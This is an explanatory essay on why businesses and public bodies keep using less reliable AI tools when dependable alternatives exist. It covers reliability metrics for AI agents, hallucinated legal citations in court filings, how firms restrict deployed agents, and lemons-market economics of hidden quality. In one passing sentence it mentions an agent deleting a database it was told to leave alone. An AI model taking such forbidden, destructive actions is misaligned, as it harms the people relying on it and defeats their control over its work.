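# Why organizations keep using less reliable AI when dependable alternatives exist

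## What counts as less reliable AI and as a dependable alternative

Businesses and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, process invoices, answer customers and write software. Some use an AI tool for a job even though an available alternative, such as a different AI tool, ordinary software or a person, would do it more dependably. Judging whether that choice is a mistake, and explaining it if it is, first requires a definition of "less reliable".

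Suppose a clerk needs to total a column of expense claims in Microsoft Excel. The SUM formula returns the same total every time. Excel also offers a COPILOT function, which sends the clerk's request and the numbers to an AI model and puts the model's reply in the cell. On its help page, *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft tells users to choose formulas such as SUM for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and to avoid the AI function for financial reporting. In April 2026 Microsoft also described the function as non-deterministic, meaning that recalculating the same cell can give a different answer. A clerk who adds the column with COPILOT anyway has passed over a better tool in the same program. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* calls it "quite likely" that some people will do this, which is a forecast and not a count of users.

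### Language models, agents and hallucination

The model behind COPILOT is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds its reply to a request (a prompt) piece by piece from those predictions. The choice of each piece usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

An agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions with tools, such as editing files or issuing refunds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the common design, in which surrounding software lets a language model work in a loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run such loops, but each does one job, whereas an agent built on a language model can attempt almost any office task.

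A hallucination is a fluent AI output that states something false or invented as fact. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Many AI failures are wrong actions rather than hallucinations, such as when an agent refunds the wrong amount or deletes a database it was told to leave alone.

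### Capability and reliability

Capability is how hard a task a system can complete, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how well its failures stay within bounds, regardless of its average success rate.

Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can differ in reliability. Suppose one always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, while the other has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. An office can learn which tasks the first agent completes and give the rest to people, but it has to check all of the second agent's work.

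Rabanser's team, based at Princeton University, borrowed its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the work, the comparison is with a reliable coworker, who doesn't get things right today and wrong tomorrow, and who says so when unsure. The full study has four dimensions:

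- Consistency is repeatable behavior under identical conditions. It covers the outcome, the steps the agent takes and the computing resources it uses.
- Robustness is stability when conditions change. The team divides an agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. The alterations include reworded instructions, failing tools and renamed data fields.
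- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tells a user when to trust it. This has two parts. Calibration asks whether tasks done with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination asks whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. An agent that reports 70% on everything may be perfectly calibrated and still give no clue about which answers to check.
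- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is bounded harm. It combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the breach is.

The consistency of outcomes is measured by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Of the two 60% agents above, the one with fixed strengths scores 1 and the other scores 0.04.

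A task that always fails also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71.

Another measure of consistency is how often an agent succeeds on every one of several tries. Programmers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. That suits work in which an automatic test can pick out the good attempt, but a customer asking for a refund gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent tries has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of succeeding on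 all five.

The 59% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth would get five out of five on 90% of tasks. Real agents fall in between. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of simulated retail requests on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. If every request had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. Much of what looks like bad luck in a single run is therefore a consistent weakness on particular tasks. Buyers can find these weaknesses by testing a tool repeatedly on their own work.

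### What the tests show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings, and it passes if the database ends up in the one correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the team kept the 26 verified ones.

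Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's replies where possible, but outcomes still varied because rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the load on a provider's servers can change a model's output. In further runs, they reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

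Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it. The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

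Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One suggested explanation is that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also be steady failure, since the formula rewards an agent that never succeeds. The result does not mean that older or weaker models are more dependable overall. On the dashboard, the six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate, though in a different order. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 with 74.6% accuracy, and the most accurate scores 0.85 with 80.0%. These results give little support to the idea that buyers face a steep trade-off between accuracy and reliability.

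The overall score also rests on debatable choices. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness equally, and leaves out safety because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster in the average. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of draft papers, objected that a financial firm would care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven computing costs. The reviewer also questioned the reliance on self-reported confidence and on an AI judge of harm. Rabanser and colleagues concede that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of real work, and that they tried only one software setup for each.

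A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because a system that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%. But they put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

The data are also aging. As of November 25, 2026, Princeton University still listed the same 15 agents, the newest built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

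*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, does test those models, on simpler material. It uses 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model must answer each variant correctly four times. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models was under seven points on a single try and 29 points on the strictest measure. The exam includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, which makes the scores a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use.

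Smaller models mostly did worse here, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 18.6%. This is compatible with the Princeton result because the two measures treat steady failure differently. A model that fails a prompt every time gets full marks for consistency under (2p − 1)² and zero under the sixteen-answer test. Kelly and colleagues trace roughly half of the shortfall to prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half to prompts that it got right only some of the time. Their test therefore mixes accuracy with consistency, but it does show that even current models do not succeed every time on tasks most people find easy.

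The particular model is a better guide to reliability than the company that makes it. Rabanser and colleagues found that the three providers perform similarly overall, with some differences on particular measures, such as better calibration in Anthropic's models. In the data from Kelly and colleagues, the three companies' best models span 19 points on the sixteen-answer test, while OpenAI's own models range from 92.4% down to 25.6% and Google's from 85.8% to 18.6%. The dependable alternative will often be something other than a rival chatbot, such as a formula, a database search, a trained employee, or the same model with checks built around it.

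### An illustration with 1,000 invoices

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on cost. A firm has 1,000 invoices to process and can use one of two tools. Tool A gets 95% right and never flags an error. Tool B gets 90% right and flags 90 of its 100 errors for a person to fix. An unnoticed error costs $500, through a wrong payment and the work of recovering it. A flagged error costs $5 of a clerk's time.

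| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct invoices | 950 | 900 |
| Flagged errors | 0 | 90 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of flagged errors | $0 | $450 |
| Cost of hidden errors | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost of errors | $25,000 | $5,450 |

Tool A has the better success rate, but its errors cost more than four times as much in total as Tool B's. B remains cheaper as long as a hidden error costs more than $11.25. Even if B also flagged all 900 of its correct invoices, at $5 each, its total would rise to $9,950, which is still below A's. B has discrimination, in the sense defined above, and a comparison of average accuracy would miss it.

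The ranking depends on how the firm works. If a clerk could check every invoice for $5 and catch every mistake, tool A with full checking would cost $5,000 and rank slightly ahead. This is one of several situations in which the less reliable tool is a sound choice.

### Three conditions for a true case

Many stories about bad AI purchases have an ordinary explanation. A choice is puzzling only if the alternative was available and more dependable on the task, and the buyer could have known that.

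A dependable alternative counts as available only if the organization can use it for the task at hand. A careful employee who needs three weeks is not an alternative for a report due on Friday, and neither is software that the firm cannot afford or that its security department has refused to approve. The clerk adding up expenses could have used the spreadsheet's SUM function in the next cell. But SUM can't sort 5,000 customer comments into complaints and compliments, so a clerk with that task can realistically choose only between other AI tools and several days of reading.

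Dependability has to be judged for each task, because rankings change from one task to the next. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on jobs of increasing length and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short jobs to 52.1% on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short jobs but dropped from 94.9% to 66.7%, while three other models stayed at about 80% or higher. It was therefore a good choice for short jobs, but a firm that chose it for very long ones passed over a better option. Success rates measure capability more directly than reliability, but reliability also has to be judged by task.

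People are not always the dependable alternative either. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate prompts to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator, and individuals answered correctly 80.3% of the time. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models showed the reverse order. The people and the models did not get identical sets of prompts, so only the order is comparable. This order suggests that a person is a good substitute for AI when counting objects in a photograph, but a doubtful one for long logical deductions, which the models almost always got right.

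What the buyer could have known means what a reasonable effort would have turned up before the decision: the seller's own warnings, published tests, or a trial on a sample of the firm's work. The Excel case clearly meets this test, since Microsoft publishes the advice. Most purchases are much less clear because the quality of an AI tool is hard to observe from outside. If the buyer had no practical way to find out how reliable the tool was, missing information explains the choice.

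### Adoption, intensity and selection

Organizations make three separate choices about AI: whether to use it (adoption), how much to use it (intensity), and which tool to use (selection). An accounts office adopts AI when it starts using it to read invoices. It changes the intensity when it raises the share of invoices that go through the system from a tenth to nine tenths. It makes a selection when it buys tool A when tool B is also available.

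The puzzle concerns selection, but much of the research on AI in organizations measures adoption or intensity, and evidence about one does not carry over to another. A survey might find that nearly every firm in an industry uses AI because its competitors do, yet all of those firms could have bought the most dependable tool on the market. An order from the chief executive to use AI daily can likewise raise intensity without changing the choice of tool. The reliability tests described above measure how much the options differ, but they do not provide direct evidence about any of the three choices because the researchers tested tools and did not study buyers.

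When the dependable alternative is not AI, deciding to adopt AI also means choosing it over that alternative. The clerk with the column of expenses rejects the better tool by deciding to use AI for the sum. In such cases, evidence about adoption can help explain why organizations keep using less reliable AI, provided that it shows what the AI replaced and how well the old method worked.

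## When choosing the less reliable tool is reasonable

A firm that picks the less reliable of two tools may have weighed reliability against speed, price and range and made the better choice overall. The argument for this choice has four premises: the less reliable tool does more kinds of work, its errors are easy to catch, the firm learns from using it early, and AI tools improve so fast that today's faults won't last. Easy checking can justify the choice by itself, but if checking is difficult, the choice can be wrong even when the other three premises hold.

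### A break-even example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI tool drafts letters, and each draft saves an employee 30 minutes. Checking a draft takes 10 minutes. One draft in five is so poor that the employee has to redo it, which takes 40 minutes, or an average of 8 minutes per draft. The net gain is 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 minutes per draft. If checking takes 25 minutes, the employee loses 3 minutes per draft. The tool saves time only if checking takes less than 22 minutes.

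That calculation compares using the tool with writing letters by hand, so it addresses only whether to adopt the tool. To consider which tool to choose, suppose a more dependable one is also available. Only one in 20 of its drafts needs redoing, but it does less of the work and saves only 20 minutes.

| Minutes per draft | Saved | Checking | Redoing, on average | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable tool | 30 | 10 | 8 | +12 |
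| Less reliable tool, slow check | 30 | 25 | 8 | −3 |
| Dependable tool | 20 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Dependable tool, light check | 20 | 5 | 2 | +13 |

If both tools get the same 10-minute check, the less reliable one saves 4 minutes. The dependable tool is faster only when the employee trusts it enough to halve the checking. A firm that requires a full check of every draft can't save that time, so it has less reason to pay for reliability.

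If the less reliable tool sends its letters without anyone reading them, the firm saves the full 30 minutes each time, but one letter in five goes out wrong. If a bad letter takes H minutes to put right, the average gain is 30 − 0.2H minutes. Skipping the check is better while H is below 90, and the tool loses more time than it saves once H passes 150. A clumsy internal memo probably takes less than 90 minutes to put right, while a mistaken payment can take far more than 150. The same tool, with the same error rate, can therefore suit work that a person reviews and fail when it acts unattended.

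Reviewers also miss errors. If the employee overlooks one bad draft in ten, 2% of all letters go out with errors, and the 12-minute gain disappears once each one creates about 640 minutes of extra work, or just under 11 hours.

How easily errors can be caught depends on the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or piloted agents. Teams with coding agents could run the code and its tests, which catches many faults within minutes. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval learned of some errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Few of the teams had fast automatic checks like those for code.

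### Range, learning and improvement

A general chatbot can draft, summarize, translate and answer questions under one license, and staff have to learn only one program. That range is a reason to own the chatbot, but it justifies using it for a task another tool does more reliably only when adding that tool would cost more than the errors it would prevent. If a specialist program would prevent $600 of mistakes a year and costs $1,000, the firm does better to accept the mistakes. The clerk adding up expenses in Excel already had the SUM formula, so range was no reason to use the AI function instead.

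The argument from learning relies on option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a trial of an unproven tool costs $2,000 in staff time, and there is a 30% chance that the tool saves the firm $10,000. The average saving is $3,000, which is more than the trial costs, so the trial is worth running even though seven in ten such trials lose money.

Using a less reliable tool to learn from it makes sense only if the firm measures the result and is prepared to stop, because otherwise the result can't change its decision. A small trial is also easier to justify than a rollout to a whole department, since 20 employees can often find out what 2,000 would. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams and ran a survey covering 86 deployed systems, and the answers raise doubts about how much firms learn. Only 39% of survey respondents compared their agents with existing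 software or with people doing the job, while 26% reported that no meaningful comparison existed. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks, though they did use trials with live users and expert feedback.

What a firm learns can also go out of date. The instructions and tests a team writes tend to fit one model's behavior, and some teams told Pan and colleagues that upgrades had broken working systems. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. Knowledge of the firm's own process, such as which customer requests are hard, should last longer than knowledge of how to prompt a particular model.

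Rapid improvement alone is a reason to wait, because the firm can use another tool now and buy the improving one once it is dependable. Improvement favors buying now only if something else is also true, for instance that early users build skills that late ones lack. Rival tools improve too, so improvement alone doesn't favor the one that is behind.

Some kinds of error also do not decline steadily from one model to the next. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A buyer in 2024 who extrapolated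 from the earlier decline would have been wrong about GPT-5.1. OpenAI has released newer models since, so 6.57% is not a current rate.

In the same experiment, newer models put more citations into each document and cited more obscure cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark that more than 500 other decisions had cited, whereas the typical case that GPT-4o cited had as few as 105 citations. Liu and colleagues argue that less famous cases are harder to verify, so a lawyer's checking time may rise even as the share of invented cases falls.

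### Legal research as a test

Law is a good test of these premises because courts describe the errors in public and lawyers had other ways to do the work. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case, and their reply cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

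Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI invented, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reported 2,184 on October 10, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by late November.

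These totals can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written passages that were correct or went unchallenged. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point.

However, Robert reports that the number of cases worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools, which would support the premise that AI improves quickly. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and the counts for the most recent quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He does not consider the total large.

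Whether these lawyers made a poor choice depends on what else they could have used. Two possible alternatives are an AI research tool built for lawyers and looking up each case in a database before citing it. The evidence for these alternatives is very different.

#### Specialist AI tools

Specialist research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Sellers made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

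*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested those claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, simple facts about cases, and questions containing a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4. People with legal training scored every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

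The specialist tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, with Westlaw's tool at the top of that range. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and properly sourced. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI but left more than 60% of the questions without a full answer. In one typical error, Westlaw's tool reported a Supreme Court ruling as the opposite of what the Court had decided. The link led to a real case, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the seller's narrow sense.

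All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the comparison favored them because GPT-4 had no database or web access. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. A lawyer in 2024 who wanted an answer to most questions had a reason to prefer GPT-4.

Those rates are now out of date. LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool by the time the study appeared, and general chatbots can now search the web. A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and practicing lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, as did the specialist tools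 on average, but the specialist tools averaged six points higher for their sources. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%, though the lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for it.

On these results, a lawyer who chose ChatGPT got answers that were at least as accurate but had worse sources. However, the test includes none of the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major seller took part and then kept its results private. The published results may therefore make specialist tools look better than they are. Vals AI also asked each product every question at least three times to reduce the variation between answers. The resulting average is a fairer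 measure of capability, but it doesn't show how consistent a product is, which matters to a lawyer who asks only once.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticizes this research more broadly, arguing that the studies measure different tasks and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. They can't show that specialist tools will keep outperforming general ones.

Court records don't show which tool fails more often either. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found a named AI tool in only 34. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those and Westlaw's tools in six, but ChatGPT may simply have more users. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*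 (2026) cites the case as evidence that specialist systems still hallucinate.

So it isn't clear that a lawyer who chose ChatGPT over a specialist AI tool passed up a dependable alternative. This is direct evidence about how people choose tools, and it mostly supports the view that such choices aren't puzzling.

#### Looking the case up

The argument is much weaker when the alternative is an ordinary search. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service on CourtListener, an online archive of court decisions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. A user pastes in a citation and the service opens the case, if it exists. For the narrow task of confirming that a case is real, this is far more dependable than asking a chatbot. Since *Mata*, lawyers have also had ample warning that chatbots invent cases.

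A lawyer can reasonably use a chatbot to write a first draft but is wrong to rely on it to verify the citations. A lawyer who files them without searching for them has passed over a better tool.

Lack of time is the usual defense. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who told courts they were too busy to check. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and she describes overworked attorneys with little support. The 90% figure suggests that many of these lawyers had nobody else to do the checking. It doesn't prove that small practices err more often than large firms, because they make up much of the American legal profession.

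Skipping the search could still benefit a hurried lawyer on average if the chance of detection is low. Vaquill found 158 American lawyer entries with a penalty or fee award above $1, and the median amount was $3,000. But the choice can be wasteful overall, because much of the harm falls on the client, whose case suffers, and on the opposing lawyers and court staff, who have to hunt for decisions that don't exist.

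Many people who represent themselves in court can't afford a lawyer or a commercial legal database, and courts have noted that they often don't know AI can invent cases. A chatbot may be the best drafting help available to them, and a free case-law search is an alternative only if somebody tells them they need it.

A search also catches only one kind of error. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain* that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support. Finding that error requires reading the case. AI can help, but checking its warnings still takes work. Liu and colleagues built a checking agent on GPT-5 that caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs, but its overall score implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

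Demir's own experiment gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks of caution. Models read 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and had to pick the holding (the court's ruling on a legal point) that the case was cited for. For 1,670 passages, Demir had removed the right holding from the options, so the correct answer was "none". Six general language models still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so for 30%. But Jev also wrongly answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was an option, compared with under 8% for every general model.

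Compared with the most cautious general model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks and caused at least 660 more needless lookups. Its caution is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about five times as harmful as a needless lookup. The figure is approximate because it ignores cases where a model picked the wrong holding although the right one was on the list. Demir knows of no estimate of the actual ratio in legal research. It is surely well above five for a brief that goes to a judge. It could be lower for a lawyer collecting ideas at the start of a case, and the general model would then be the sensible choice.

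### How firms restrict the agents they deploy

The study by Pan and colleagues, who gathered their data between April and November 2025, suggests that firms care about reliability, because most limited how long their agents worked alone. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

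Other restrictions limit the damage when an agent fails. One agent that investigates software outages can read the live system but not change it, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. Some teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there matter less and an expert is close by. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately give up some capability to keep more control.

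Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed commercial models, often the strongest available at the time. Engineers picked among them by testing them on the job, then made the system reliable by building limits around the model rather than by choosing a modest one. An outsider who looked only at the model might conclude that the firm had chosen unreliable AI, even though the whole system, including the person who approves its work, was fairly dependable.

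In the study, 83% of practitioners who had evaluated other ways of reaching the same goal preferred agents to ordinary software or to people. Speed was one reason. Interviewed teams reported that even agents that took several minutes finished about ten times faster than people. This mattered most where staff were short and a careful employee, who would have been more dependable, was often unavailable.

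These findings count against the idea that organizations in general neglect reliability, but the sample leans toward careful ones. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and events for people who build agents, and they analyzed only systems that had reached a pilot or regular use. This leaves out projects that failed earlier and offices where employees just paste their work into a chatbot. The restrictions are also better evidence of how much freedom firms give an agent than of which agent they buy.

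## Why buyers often cannot tell which AI is dependable

Buyers can weigh reliability against price and speed only if they can judge it before choosing. An accounts office can't work out from a price list and an average test score how often a tool will misread its invoices. Economists have studied markets with hidden quality for decades, and their main result partly applies to AI.

### The market for lemons

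The classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of second-hand cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell by looking at it. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality buyers expect. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars still on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

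In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and buyers value it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars of quality below p will sell, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. Buyers value the average car on offer at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody sells a car.

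In a hypothetical AI market, a dependable tool is worth $1,000 a year to a firm and costs its seller $800 to provide. An undependable tool is worth $400 and costs $200. If half the tools are dependable and buyers can't tell which, the average tool is worth $700, so buyers will pay at most $700. Dependable sellers would lose at least $100 per customer, so they leave the market. Only undependable tools remain, and the price falls to $400 or less. If more than two thirds of the tools were dependable, the average value would exceed $800 and dependable sellers could stay. They would still earn $600 less per customer than their undependable rivals, which weakens the incentive to invest in dependability.

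The market for AI tools hasn't collapsed in this way, possibly because Akerlof's result requires sellers to know more than buyers. If both sides know equally little, trade continues at a price that reflects the expected quality. An AI company may know its product's average performance well but have little idea how it will handle one firm's invoices. Good sellers then have less reason to leave, but buyers still can't tell which tool to pick, which is enough to explain poor choices even if the rest of the model doesn't apply.

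### Testing and experience

Reliability is hardest to judge when failures are rare. Suppose one tool fails on 1% of invoices and another on 2%. If a firm tries ten invoices on each, even the worse tool has an 82% chance of making no mistakes. The firm would need to check about 2,300 invoices per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At five minutes per check, that is about 190 hours of work for each tool. The firm would still learn little about how the tools handle contracts or customer emails, and the results might not hold after the seller updates the model.

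Large differences in reliability take much less testing to find. If one tool fails on 5% of invoices and the other on 25%, testing each on about 50 invoices is enough to detect the difference. Buyers may therefore miss a small difference because quality is hard to observe, but that is a poor explanation for missing a large difference on a common task.

AI also differs from used cars because a firm can usually try a tool cheaply and then use it every day. That experience should reveal problems the seller didn't disclose, but only if users find out when the tool was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had only two possible answers, but people in an earlier trial got just 47% right. Participants answered 30 questions and then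 discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and they measured how often it persuaded the participant in the fifth.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-correct assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they relied on the correct assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers found no real difference in reliance between the two. Trust began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

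No product on sale is wrong every time, so the experiment exaggerates how bad a tool can be. That makes the result without feedback more worrying, because a tool that is wrong one time in 20 should be even harder to detect. The experiment measures how much people rely on a tool they already have, which is closer to intensity of use than to selection. It suggests that experience will correct a bad choice much sooner in programming, where failed tests expose many errors, than in work such as summarizing meetings, where an error may never be noticed.

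### What a label can tell a buyer

Akerlof's remedies for hidden quality include guarantees, brand names and the licensing of professionals such as doctors. A reliability badge from an independent tester would work much like a license. Its value would depend on how often unreliable tools also receive it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 tools are reliable. The badge goes to 90% of the reliable tools, which is 54, and to 20% of the unreliable ones, which is 8. Of the 62 tools with a badge, 54 are reliable, or 87%. Of the 38 without one, only 6 are reliable, or 16%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a tool with a badge is reliable is:

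(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

A buyer who began with a 60% chance of picking a reliable tool can raise it to 87% by choosing one with the badge. But if only 10 of the 100 tools were reliable, the badge would go to 9 reliable tools and 18 unreliable ones, so a tool with the badge would have only a 33% chance of being reliable. The badge also helps less if unreliable tools can get it easily. If 60 of the tools were reliable but 60% of the unreliable ones also had the badge, the chance that a tool with the badge was reliable would fall from 87% to 69%.

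### An experimental market for AI

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market with labels of this kind. They recruited 330 people online and had each make 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones, the lemons, 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, which counted toward a cash bonus.

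Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct. A new set of ten systems then replaced the old one, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Each set contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group, and participants did not know the number.

The groups also saw different information. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. For each number of lemons, 50 participants had no disclosure and another 50 had partial disclosure. A further 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system with full disclosure. They also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which, combined with the accuracy score, identified the good system with certainty.

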